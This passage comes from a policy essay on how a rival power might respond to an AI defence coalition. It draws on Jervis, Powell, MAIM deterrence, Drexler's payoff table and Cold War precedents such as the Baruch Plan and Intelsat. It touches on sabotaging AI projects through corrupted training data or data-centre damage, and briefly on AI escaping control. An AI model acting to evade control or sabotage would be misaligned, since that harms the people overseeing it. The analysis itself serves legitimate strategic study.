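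The country also takes the coalition's terms as given, when in reality it would bargain. In case 3 the coalition could win the country over by cutting the coercion risk for members from 0.30 to just under 0.23, perhaps by giving the country a veto over operations on its own networks. In case 4 the country joins anyway, so the coalition doesn't need to offer it any concessions. The states with the most to fear and no alternative would probably get the worst terms. A coalition can also demand concessions from a state that wants to join. Until 1950 Australia saw Japan as its main security threat and opposed Japan's recovery, but in 1951, with an American alliance on offer, it signed a peace agreement that made large economic concessions to Japan.

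Gallop (2016), in *Bargaining and war in multi actor disputes*, shows that when more than two states are involved, there may be no agreement that they all prefer to fighting, contrary to the usual result in theories of war. Two AI powers may find it easier to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a treaty to stop an AI race and finds that joining could benefit even a state with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values for the prize and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader still refused, the state behind could offer it concessions.

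The example also leaves out the coalition's own behaviour. It treats the risk of coercion as a given number, but the lead state chooses whether to coerce. Wang (2025) models a superpower and two weaker nations, and argues that the superpower gives up potential targets when it takes allies, and that wealthy, weak nations are more useful to it as targets than as allies. Wang's model is about war, but a rich country with poor cyber defences should perhaps estimate its risk of coercion as higher than a poor country with similar defences would.

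Real governments also have more than three options. Chong (2003), in *Revisiting Responses To Power Preponderance*, argues for looking beyond the choice between balancing and bandwagoning. The country might, for example, join only for pathogen detection, which would give the coalition little access to its ministries. It would get less protection from rogue agents but face less risk of coercion. Depending on the numbers, this could be better than any of the three options in the table.

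Finally, the example leaves out time. The country in case 1 might join a coalition it trusts and find, ten years later, that a new government in the lead state has turned it into the coalition of case 3. By then the country has opened its networks and can no longer resist, so it loses 20 units instead of the 16.5 it would have lost as an independent opponent. Staying out for the first ten years would have kept that option open, but the country would have given up 6 units to save 3.5. With these numbers, it should join even if it is certain that the coalition will turn on it. If the bad period lasted twice as long, staying out would save 7 units, and the country should stay out from the start.

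## How a rival power may read the coalition and respond

Unlike the country in the worked example, which could only choose a side, a rival power can build comparable AI and may also be able to damage the coalition's AI before it is finished. Its response will depend largely on what it thinks the coalition is for. Even a lead state that sincerely wants only protection could give the rival good reason to expect worse.

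### Jervis's four situations

Jervis thought the security dilemma was much worse when attack had the advantage over defence and when states could not tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If a state can offset a dollar of its opponent's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, arms races tend to settle down. If striking first is better than waiting, a crisis can easily become a war. When states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, a state that wants only safety can buy weapons that would be little use to an aggressor.

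Combining these conditions gives four situations. Jervis wrote about armies and missiles, so the AI services in the table are only the closest matches.

| Situation | What Jervis expected | Closest AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage and the means look alike | "Doubly dangerous": states that want only safety behave like aggressors | Finding flaws in old software that owners are slow to repair |
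| Defence has the advantage but the means look alike | A milder dilemma, in which all sides can often be safe | Finding flaws in software that updates within days |
| Attack has the advantage but the means look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | Detecting engineered pathogens |
| Defence has the advantage and the means look different | "Doubly stable" | Supplying software with hardly any flaws to exploit |

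Finding software flaws can favour attackers or defenders, depending on how quickly repairs reach the computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, where a known flaw can stay open for years. A power company may be unable to stop its control system for repairs, or the firm that wrote the software may have closed. Outsiders cannot tell whether people searching for flaws will warn the software's owner or break in.

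Pathogen detection should alarm the rival less, but making a dangerous pathogen may be far cheaper than protecting a population from one. Jervis expected states in this position to watch each other closely and sometimes suspect each other wrongly.

The coalition would probably run all these services from the same data centres. A cautious rival would then judge the whole programme by its most dangerous part, much as European governments before 1914 saw little difference between an army that could defend and one that could invade.

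### How a shield helps its owner attack

Jervis's warning that an invulnerable state can exploit others applies to lesser defences too. He cites Churchill's report of a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936. Once Germany had fortified its western border, the minister said, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not enter German territory, and would rethink their foreign policies. By keeping France out, the forts would free the German army to threaten the countries to the east. Egypt's air defences similarly protected its troops when they attacked Israel in 1973.

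A lead state with well-protected power stations and banks could likewise attack those of another country with less fear of similar attacks in return. The effect would be more serious if the shield also protected against nuclear weapons. Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe partly because the other cannot protect its own cities. A state that could protect its cities would be free to threaten war, which is one reason many arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities. A rival that learned of an AI system for tracking submarines or disabling missiles would probably not care that its designers called it defensive.

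The coalition's promises to its members could also push it towards offensive tools. Jervis observes that a peaceful state may need the means to attack if it has promised to defend a third party from attack. A coalition that promises to protect members from rogue agents must be able to reach those agents wherever they are running, including inside the rival's territory.

The scale of the coalition's defences could also alarm a rival. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. A rival would have reason to ask the same question if the coalition followed Drexler's advice to build defences with more equipment and computing power than they should need. The surplus may be sensible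 insurance against an unknown threat, but to the rival it would look like spare capacity for an attack.

Jervis says that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a secret stock of software flaws depends on surprise. A coalition that told every software owner about the flaws it found would therefore look less threatening to the rival than one that kept them secret. Jervis also argues that fear holds international coalitions together better than hope of gain. This is why coalitions of rough equals usually defend the existing order, while single dominant nations have waged most major campaigns of expansion. His argument would reassure the rival about a coalition of equals, but in this coalition the lead state supplies most of the capability.

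### The rival's options

The rival's most obvious response is to develop its own AI faster. It would then depend on nobody and have some protection if the coalition turned hostile. It may also think that second place is worthless. Jim Mitre of RAND told a United States Senate committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most tasks, might bring a large first-mover advantage through a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But a hurried developer tests less and is more likely to lose control of its own systems. In a mathematical model from RAND, the choice to accelerate is a trade-off between these perceived risks and the perceived benefits of being first. News of the coalition's progress could easily lead the rival to accelerate.

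The rival could also organise a counter-coalition, as China began to do in July 2025 when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Jervis explains that when states expect wars to be short and decisive, they recruit allies in peacetime because there will be no time later, and the world tends to divide into two hostile camps, as Europe did after Prussia's quick victory over France. An AI attack could be over in hours, so the rival might want to arrange access to its partners' data centres and networks beforehand. Its partners would probably add little AI capability, but the coalition could not easily monitor states that signed with the rival.

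Sabotage is attractive to a rival because it may be inexpensive and easy to deny. Corrupting the data for a training run or damaging a data centre's cooling could set the coalition back by months without anyone being sure who did it. A missile strike would do more damage but leave less doubt about who was responsible. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

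Finally, the rival could negotiate terms for joining the coalition. As a member, it would see the systems it fears up close, and it could bargain harder than a small country because the coalition needs it more. For example, it might refuse to rely on security hardware that only the lead state had designed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that contain a security processor from each of two blocs and lock if the processors' outputs differ. To join, the rival would have to allow foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, where it probably also does military work.

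A sensible rival would combine these responses. It could apply to join while speeding up its own programme and planting malicious code in the coalition's networks in case the talks fail. The lead state would then see evidence of both cooperation and hostility.

### Powell's commitment problem

The rival may feel that it has to act soon. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why two states can go to war even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would prefer a deal. This can happen when power is about to shift quickly, because the state that is gaining power cannot make a binding promise to be moderate later.

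Suppose the coalition and the rival are dividing influence worth 1 unit a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The coalition would have a 0.4 probability of winning a war today and a 0.8 probability next year, when its systems are ready. If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If it waits, the coalition could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from a war and would accept no less in a bargain, which leaves the rival 0.36.

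Even if the coalition offered the rival everything for the first year, the rival would be only 0.52 better off that year than if it had fought. It would then be 0.12 worse off in every later year, so after five of those years it would have done better to fight. A permanent promise to leave the rival half would be better than war for both sides, since the coalition can expect only 0.32 from fighting now. But the coalition could get 0.64 by fighting next year, and nothing would force it to keep the promise.

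If the rival cares enough about the future, Powell's condition for war in this case is:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning, and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rival fights when it expects a rise of more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough to make it fight. This is somewhat reassuring about nuclear powers, because an all-out war between them would destroy far more than half. Sabotage destroys much less, so a smaller rise could justify it. But war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, whereas sabotage usually only delays the rise, so the rival might have to repeat it.

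Powell shows that the same mechanism operates when striking first gives an advantage. A state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which shifts power in the opponent's favour. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. AI weapons that work mainly by surprise could produce an advantage of that size.

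Concessions can also shift power, as the surrender of Czechoslovakia's border defences did in 1938. Building on work by James Fearon, Powell finds that states can avoid war over such concessions if each one changes the balance only a little. This suggests that a rival joining the coalition should both open its data centres and receive services in stages, so that neither side takes one very large risk.

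Learning more about the other side does not always make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and that this made it more willing to fight. He adds that a state may choose war because deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A rival paying for an AI race with no end in sight could start to think this way.

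The coalition can influence how quickly power shifts, because it decides how fast to build. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to arm. If an adversary can see the state arming, the threat of a preventive attack should stop the buildup. War becomes more likely when a state can arm in secret, because its adversary may then attack on suspicion alone.

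### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage already restrains the AI powers. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. They argue that a bid for AI dominance threatens a rival whether or not it succeeds, because one state could end up controlling an AI strong enough to dominate everyone else, or the AI may escape control and endanger every country. The rival therefore has good reason to stop the project early, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Expecting this response should deter a state from making the attempt.

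Hendrycks and colleagues direct this argument largely at proposals for the United States to build superintelligence in a secret national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. They doubt that China would wait for the result. A project that size would be hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat, and China would have more reason to act preventively as its time to do so ran out.

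An open coalition is not quite the same as a bid for dominance by one state, but a rival would look at what the data centres could train as well as at the membership list. If the lead state trained its strongest models for the coalition in its own data centres, those models would be just as capable however many states signed the treaty.

The coalition's shared defences could also weaken this form of deterrence. Hacking is the rival's safest method of sabotage, and the coalition aims to make its members hard to hack. Each improvement in its cyber defences would remove some of the rival's covert options and bring it closer to a choice between bombing and giving in. The rival might then decide to use its access to members' systems before losing it. Good cyber defence could therefore provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, unless the rival receives the same defences or has some other assurance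 about the lead state's plans.

### Objections to sabotage deterrence

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as an analogue of nuclear deterrence. An important weakness of the analogy is that a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, while a state practising MAIM has to attack first, based on its own estimate of what a half-trained model will be able to do. That estimate could easily be wrong, and the state's opponent would see the attack as an unprovoked act of war.

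Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side make clear in advance how it would escalate, from espionage through covert sabotage to open attack. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, to reduce deaths if a strike came, and holding inspections that could show which projects are harmless. They argue that rivals can already sabotage AI projects, whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. That is a fair reply to critics who only dislike the threats, but the ability to attack a data centre does not show that a government would risk war to do it.

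Another objection is that the rival might not notice in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers how much warning China would have of an American superintelligence. If the change took months or years, China would probably have time to see it and respond. A sudden jump, perhaps from a better algorithm, could catch it unawares, though this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. The paper also discusses Chinese scepticism that ever larger models lead to superintelligence, and a government that does not believe in the danger has little reason to start a conflict over it.

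The rival might also have less to fear than MAIM assumes. IAPS points out that a state can protect its nuclear command systems from disabling cyberattacks by keeping them off outside networks. It adds that destroying an entire arsenal before its owner reacts would be very hard, possibly even for an early superintelligence. A rival confident of this could let the coalition take the lead and still be safe from conquest. It would remain exposed to blackmail and economic pressure, which nuclear weapons do much less to prevent.

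Other writers prefer alternatives to threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

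Jervis's argument suggests that resilience would help, because a state that can survive a surprise can wait for better evidence before it acts. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the continent because it was an island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. By this reasoning, the lead state should want the rival's power grid and nuclear command to be secure too, though its own defence ministry may find that hard to accept.

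### RAND on preventive attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND ask more directly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive military action.

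How a rival responds will depend heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. Summarising research findings in *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) writes that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a trap here for government advisers. If they convince leaders that AI will change the world, they may also convince them that stopping it is worth an attack. If they keep quiet, they are hoping that the machines will somehow bring stability when they arrive. A coalition faces the same difficulty, because it has to frighten governments enough to make them join without frightening the rival into attacking.

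According to RAND's summary, uncertainty about what AGI will be like could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is. This conclusion is reasonable but doesn't help much in forecasting what a particular government will do. No state has yet faced a rival that was about to build AGI, so there are no cases to test the conclusion on.

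### Drexler's payoff table

Drexler thinks the race persists mainly because governments do not believe there is a better option. His 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* describes two great powers that each choose between seeking defensive stability and seeking domination. Each cell in the table gives the row state's payoff first.

| | Other state seeks defence | Other state seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
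| **Seek defence** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **Seek domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler values domination at only 5 more than mutual defence because he expects advanced AI to make both sides so rich that conquest would add little. He admits that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". The table includes question marks because he thinks nobody can calculate how an AI arms race would end.

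According to Drexler, governments wrongly assume that mutual defence is technically impossible. Because no state will accept subordination, they conclude that competition is the only realistic outcome. He finds the assumption odd, because people who expect superintelligent AI to be able to do almost anything still assume it could not build a stable defence. In Jervis's terms, he thinks AI could move the world from the doubly dangerous situation to the doubly stable one.

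European leaders made a similar mistake before 1914, when they believed that attack had the advantage and planned accordingly. Jervis argues that their states could have made themselves secure if the leaders had understood how much trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

On Drexler's own numbers, however, belief in defence would not be enough to make states cooperate. If the uncertain contest is worth 0 on average, each state does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. It gets 100 rather than 95 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −100 if the other also seeks domination. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Drexler says that informed states would choose cooperation if they had "mutual confidence", and much of the argument depends on that condition.

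The result changes if each side has a chance *q* of catching the other's bid for domination in time to turn it into the uncertain contest. Seeking defence is then the better choice if the chance that the other side will do the same is at least (1 − *q*) / 0.95. If half of all bids are caught, a state needs to be about 53% sure of the other side. If nine in ten are caught, 11% is enough. A government that dreads the contest, and values it at −50, needs to be only 26% sure when half are caught. Drexler is therefore right that cooperation could be rational, but states have to believe both that defence would work and that they would notice cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions, so each side can respond to the other, which a single choice does not allow.

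Drexler proposes that a state which sees the benefits of mutual defence should press one that does not to move from competition to cooperation. The obstacles he names are ignorance of what is feasible, military institutions built around winning, and the fear that an adversary will exploit any step towards cooperation. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise of punishment that may also harm the state that carries it out, while a warning describes what will follow anyway, such as the danger to both sides if the race continues. He also wants defence contractors and intelligence agencies to have a large role in building the new systems, so that they have less reason to resist.

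A rival might refuse the coalition's offer because it doubts the technology or suspects a trick, and the lead state could easily mistake this for hostility. Drexler argues that a state that understands mutual security is feasible and still rejects it signals possible hostile intent, and that the other side would naturally prepare for war. That response could backfire if the rival is merely insecure. Jervis warned that confronting such a state makes it arm faster, which then looks like proof that it was aggressive all along.

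### What a hardware lead would change

Drexler's hope that mutual defence can last depends on the great powers being roughly matched. Critics of his earlier work on AI services objected that one country might get far ahead in hardware. That country might secretly develop chips that can run much larger models than other countries' chips can. Even if its software leaked abroad, only the lead state could use it at full strength. It could then use its AI services for cyberattacks, weapons design and military planning, with little fear that the rival could stop it. People could direct the separate services towards the same end, so the lead state would not need a single AI agent with ambitions of its own. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so the rival would not find this scenario far-fetched.

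In Drexler's payoffs, winning is worth 100, losing −100 and mutual defence 95. A state with a 90% chance of victory would value the contest at 80, so it would prefer mutual defence. It would prefer to compete only if its chance of winning were above 97.5%. But this depends on Drexler's generous estimate of what both sides gain from mutual defence. If mutual defence were worth 60, a state would prefer to compete once its chance of winning exceeded 80%, and a large hardware lead might well make its leaders that confident.

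If the lead state has a 99% chance of winning, the weaker rival values the contest at −98, so its threat to compete would deter nobody. It would have had to act earlier, while the lead was smaller, and Powell describes this temptation to act early. Secrecy strengthens the temptation. If chip designs can improve in secret, the rival may act on suspicion, and an honest lead state would have trouble proving that it had no hidden advantage.

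The rival's nuclear weapons would remain an obstacle for some time, if IAPS is right about how hard they are to disable. A decisive lead would also probably leave some trace, because new chips have to be made in factories and installed in buildings with large power supplies. But neither point would reassure a rival that had noticed the buildings and could not find out what was in them.

Drexler offers a "simple truism" in reply to doubts about defence: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." For example, he says AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made a pandemic organism. But a properly positioned AI would have to operate inside the rival's laboratories and data centres, and a rival that feared the lead state's hardware would be the least willing to let it in.

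Even if the two sides had equal hardware, AI planners on both might conclude that whoever attacked first would almost certainly win. The defender might be able to stop the attack only by taking over much of the attacker's infrastructure, which the attacker might not get back.

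## Past offers of shared technology or protection that were open to the rival

A lead state could try to calm a frightened rival by offering it the same protection as everyone else. The United States made roughly this kind of offer to the Soviet Union four times during the Cold War, on atomic energy in 1946, economic aid in 1947, communications satellites in 1964 and missile defence in the 1980s. The Soviet Union turned down all four at the time, for quite different reasons, and the offers' success with other countries varied widely.

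### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, said it would give them up if the world accepted a strong system of control. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, inspect and license the rest, and control the world's uranium and thorium. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because inspectors who knew less than a bomb-maker might not recognise a bomb programme.

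Under the offer, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working and would hand over its atomic activities in stages. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the stages favoured the United States. The process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would have revealed secrets before Washington gave up anything comparable. Washington could then have abandoned the process part-way without losing much, which the paper calls a "hidden U.S. veto". Powell's work on commitment suggests a more even exchange.

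Baruch had adapted an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which would have spread atomic plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Baruch kept the idea but warned that a country that seized one of these plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone knew whether the controls worked. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto deserved the attention Baruch gave it, because if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be a threat of war, which a country could make without the Security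 Council's permission.

Soviet leaders gave the negotiations a lot of thought. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses cables from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

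Holloway doubts that any of this meant Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He could also deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly by criticising the American plan and offering a coherent alternative. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

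Baruch pressed for an early vote. Time's *Atomic Age* reports that a majority of the Commission's twelve members opposed him at first, and that he then made his first concession in months. On 30 December ten members approved the Commission's report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A cable sent home that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's objections: the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, its veto proposals amounted to revising the United Nations Charter, and a ban on the weapons should come first. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947 because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

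The United Nations' *157th plenary meeting* (1948) records how countries voted on the matter in the General Assembly that November. By then the Soviet Union had softened its position slightly, proposing that a ban and a control treaty take effect at the same time. The Assembly rejected this by 40 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions, and adopted the majority's plan by 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The six votes for the Soviet proposal came from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats. Burma, Syria, Sweden and Yemen, none of them close American allies, voted against the Soviet proposal.

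These votes committed governments to little, because everyone knew that the plan would not come into force and that no country would have to open its uranium mines to inspectors. Many governments also avoided choosing a side when they could. When India offered an amendment to the majority's resolution, the United States and the Soviet Union both voted against the amendment's first paragraph, which failed by 15 votes to 9, with 26 countries abstaining.

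The Yugoslav delegate told the Assembly that the control agency would become "a vast international espionage centre". He was defending an ally's position, but the concern had some basis, because inspectors with access to every mine and laboratory in the Soviet Union would have learned a great deal unrelated to bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

### The Marshall Plan, 1947

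On 5 June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered money to rebuild Europe. He said the policy was directed against hunger and poverty, not any country or doctrine, so the Soviet Union and the states it dominated in eastern Europe could apply. European governments would have to agree on a recovery programme among themselves. Marshall added that any government trying to block other countries' recovery could expect no help.

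The joint programme was the difficult condition because it would have required the Soviet Union to disclose information about its economy, and Poland or Czechoslovakia to plan part of its trade jointly with western governments. Some American officials intended this. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, had advised in May that the terms should lead the eastern European states to exclude themselves or stop tying their economies exclusively to the Soviet Union.

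The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, privately told American diplomats that they would prefer the Soviet Union to stay out of the Marshall Plan. They still invited the Soviets to discuss it. More than a quarter of French voters supported the Communist Party, and Bidault needed to show them that he had tried to include the Soviets.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Paris at the end of June with about a hundred advisers. He suggested that each country list its own needs and that the Americans then say how much they would pay. Bevin and Bidault insisted on a joint programme. Molotov also feared that American money would revive western Germany before the Soviet Union had received the reparations it wanted. He left on 2 July, warning that the plan would divide Europe into two groups of states.

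Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky studied the decision in Soviet archives, which began to open in the 1990s. They found that Moscow was cautiously interested in American credit at first, but grew more suspicious as it learned more about the terms and about what the western governments had agreed among themselves. Parrish argues that the plan pushed Stalin towards confrontation because he came to see it as an attempt to draw eastern Europe out of his control. Kennan's advice suggests that Stalin was at least partly right.

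Moscow first told the eastern European communist parties to attend the next conference, obstruct it and walk out with as many other delegations as they could. Within days, it told them to stay away. Czechoslovakia, which still had a coalition government, had already accepted the invitation. Stalin told a Czechoslovak delegation on 9 July that he would regard attendance as an act against the Soviet Union, and the government in Prague withdrew its acceptance the next day. The foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, reportedly said that he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as Stalin's lackey.

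Sixteen countries took part in the conference and eight declined. The United States then provided about $13 billion over roughly four years. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland joined, as did Austria, although Soviet troops occupied part of it. Finland, which needed the money but had recently lost a war to the neighbouring Soviet Union, stayed out. Walt's theory fits Finland and Czechoslovakia better than Waltz's. Neither country had an ally ready to defend it, and both gave way to the Soviet Union, which could reach them most easily, even though the United States was much stronger.

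The Soviet Union then built its own economic bloc. In the summer of 1947 it signed a series of trade agreements with eastern European governments. Czechoslovakia had been the only country to openly accept Marshall's invitation and then withdraw, but after Communists took full control there in February 1948, it was reliably on the Soviet side. In January 1949 the Soviet Union founded the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, usually called Comecon, with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Comecon did little in its first years, and it dissolved in 1991.

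Stalin would probably have tightened his hold on eastern Europe eventually. The American offer gave him a reason to do it quickly, because it showed him which governments might leave if they could.

### Intelsat, 1964

The next offer concerned communications satellites, which had commercial uses, and the Soviet Union lost much less by refusing it. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, owned and ran a worldwide network of these satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's origins in detail and proposes copying the organisation for AI.

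The United States could have built the network alone. It led the world in communications satellites, and COMSAT, the private company Congress had set up to run the American side, raised $200 million by selling shares to the public. But President Kennedy's administration wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a network imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda. Other governments also had to build ground stations or let somebody else build them, and to agree on the radio frequencies.

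Members put in capital and paid for the service. In return they got satellite links, a share of the profits, free access to the technical information, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to each member's investment, if their bids were competitive on price and quality.

Votes depended on each country's international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. All later members together could hold no more than 17%. Certain important decisions needed 12.5% in addition to the American vote, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans. If the members had not agreed after sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly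 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The first agreements were open in principle to nearly every state, but the United States kept the negotiations small. It feared that the Soviet Union would drag out any talks held at the United Nations, and that developing countries would demand one vote each. European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The main concession they won was a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk and the Europeans to be in a stronger position.

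The Soviet Union declined to join Intelsat. Soviet officials objected to the weighted votes and to the role of a private American company, COMSAT, in managing the network. The Soviet Union also had little to gain because, as Forethought points out, most of its long-distance communication was domestic. For the same reason, it would have had very few votes under a system based on international calls.

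In 1968 the Soviet Union proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, which would give every member one vote. Nine countries signed the agreement in 1971: the Soviet Union, six eastern European states, Cuba and Mongolia. On paper this was much fairer to small countries, but Intersputnik remained tiny. Most governments evidently preferred a small vote in a network that reached nearly all the places they wanted to call.

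In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to run the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow over two satellite links, one through Intelsat and the other through a Soviet system. The Soviet Union could buy a connection to Intelsat without accepting the organisation's voting rules, and the service did not let the United States see inside Soviet laboratories or factories.

New Intelsat agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979. Membership had grown from eleven countries on the first day of signing to about eighty by 1973, and it passed 140 before the end of the century. China joined in 1977, and the Soviet Union joined in 1991, a few months before it dissolved.

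Some of Intelsat's founding members also tried not to depend entirely on the United States. France and Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, but in 1974 they needed an American rocket to launch it, and the United States agreed only on condition that they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Their response was a mild form of internal balancing, and they never considered leaving Intelsat.

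Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. By then, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business. It had also lost its political purpose, since the United States no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for the loyalty of developing countries. SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in 2025. Intersputnik still exists as an intergovernmental organisation in Moscow and sells satellite capacity, most of which it leases from other operators.

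### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1987

The last of the four offers is the closest to shared AI defence, because it involved a defence that did not yet exist. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find a defence against ballistic missiles. A few days later he told reporters that a future president could offer the same defence to the Soviet Union, to prove that neither side still needed its missiles.

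Reagan set out terms for sharing missile defences in a letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in July 1986. For five years both countries would do only research, development and testing. A country that then wanted to deploy a defence would have to propose a way of sharing it and of eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two sides had not agreed after another two years, either could deploy without the other's consent.

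The two leaders met at Reykjavik that October and came close to agreeing to abolish their ballistic missiles. Reagan repeated that he would share the defence. According to the American record of the meeting, Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously, because the United States would not even sell his country oil-drilling equipment or milking machines. He said that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution". Gorbachev wanted both sides to confine their tests to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

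Soviet leaders feared, as Jervis would have expected, that a shield would help its owner to attack. Even a mediocre shield would help, because if the United States struck first, its defences would face only the Soviet missiles that had survived. Gorbachev also had no way to hold a later president to Reagan's promise, and many of Reagan's officials did not believe in it.

Gorbachev's scientific advisers thought that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI much more cheaply than the United States could build it, for instance with decoys and extra warheads. Pavel Podvig, who has studied papers from the Soviet defence industry, finds that the industry used SDI to win approval for large programmes of its own, and that the leadership gradually became less worried about SDI. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which he signed that December.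 He had come to think that the shield was less dangerous than it had looked. The offer to share it seems to have played no part in his decision.

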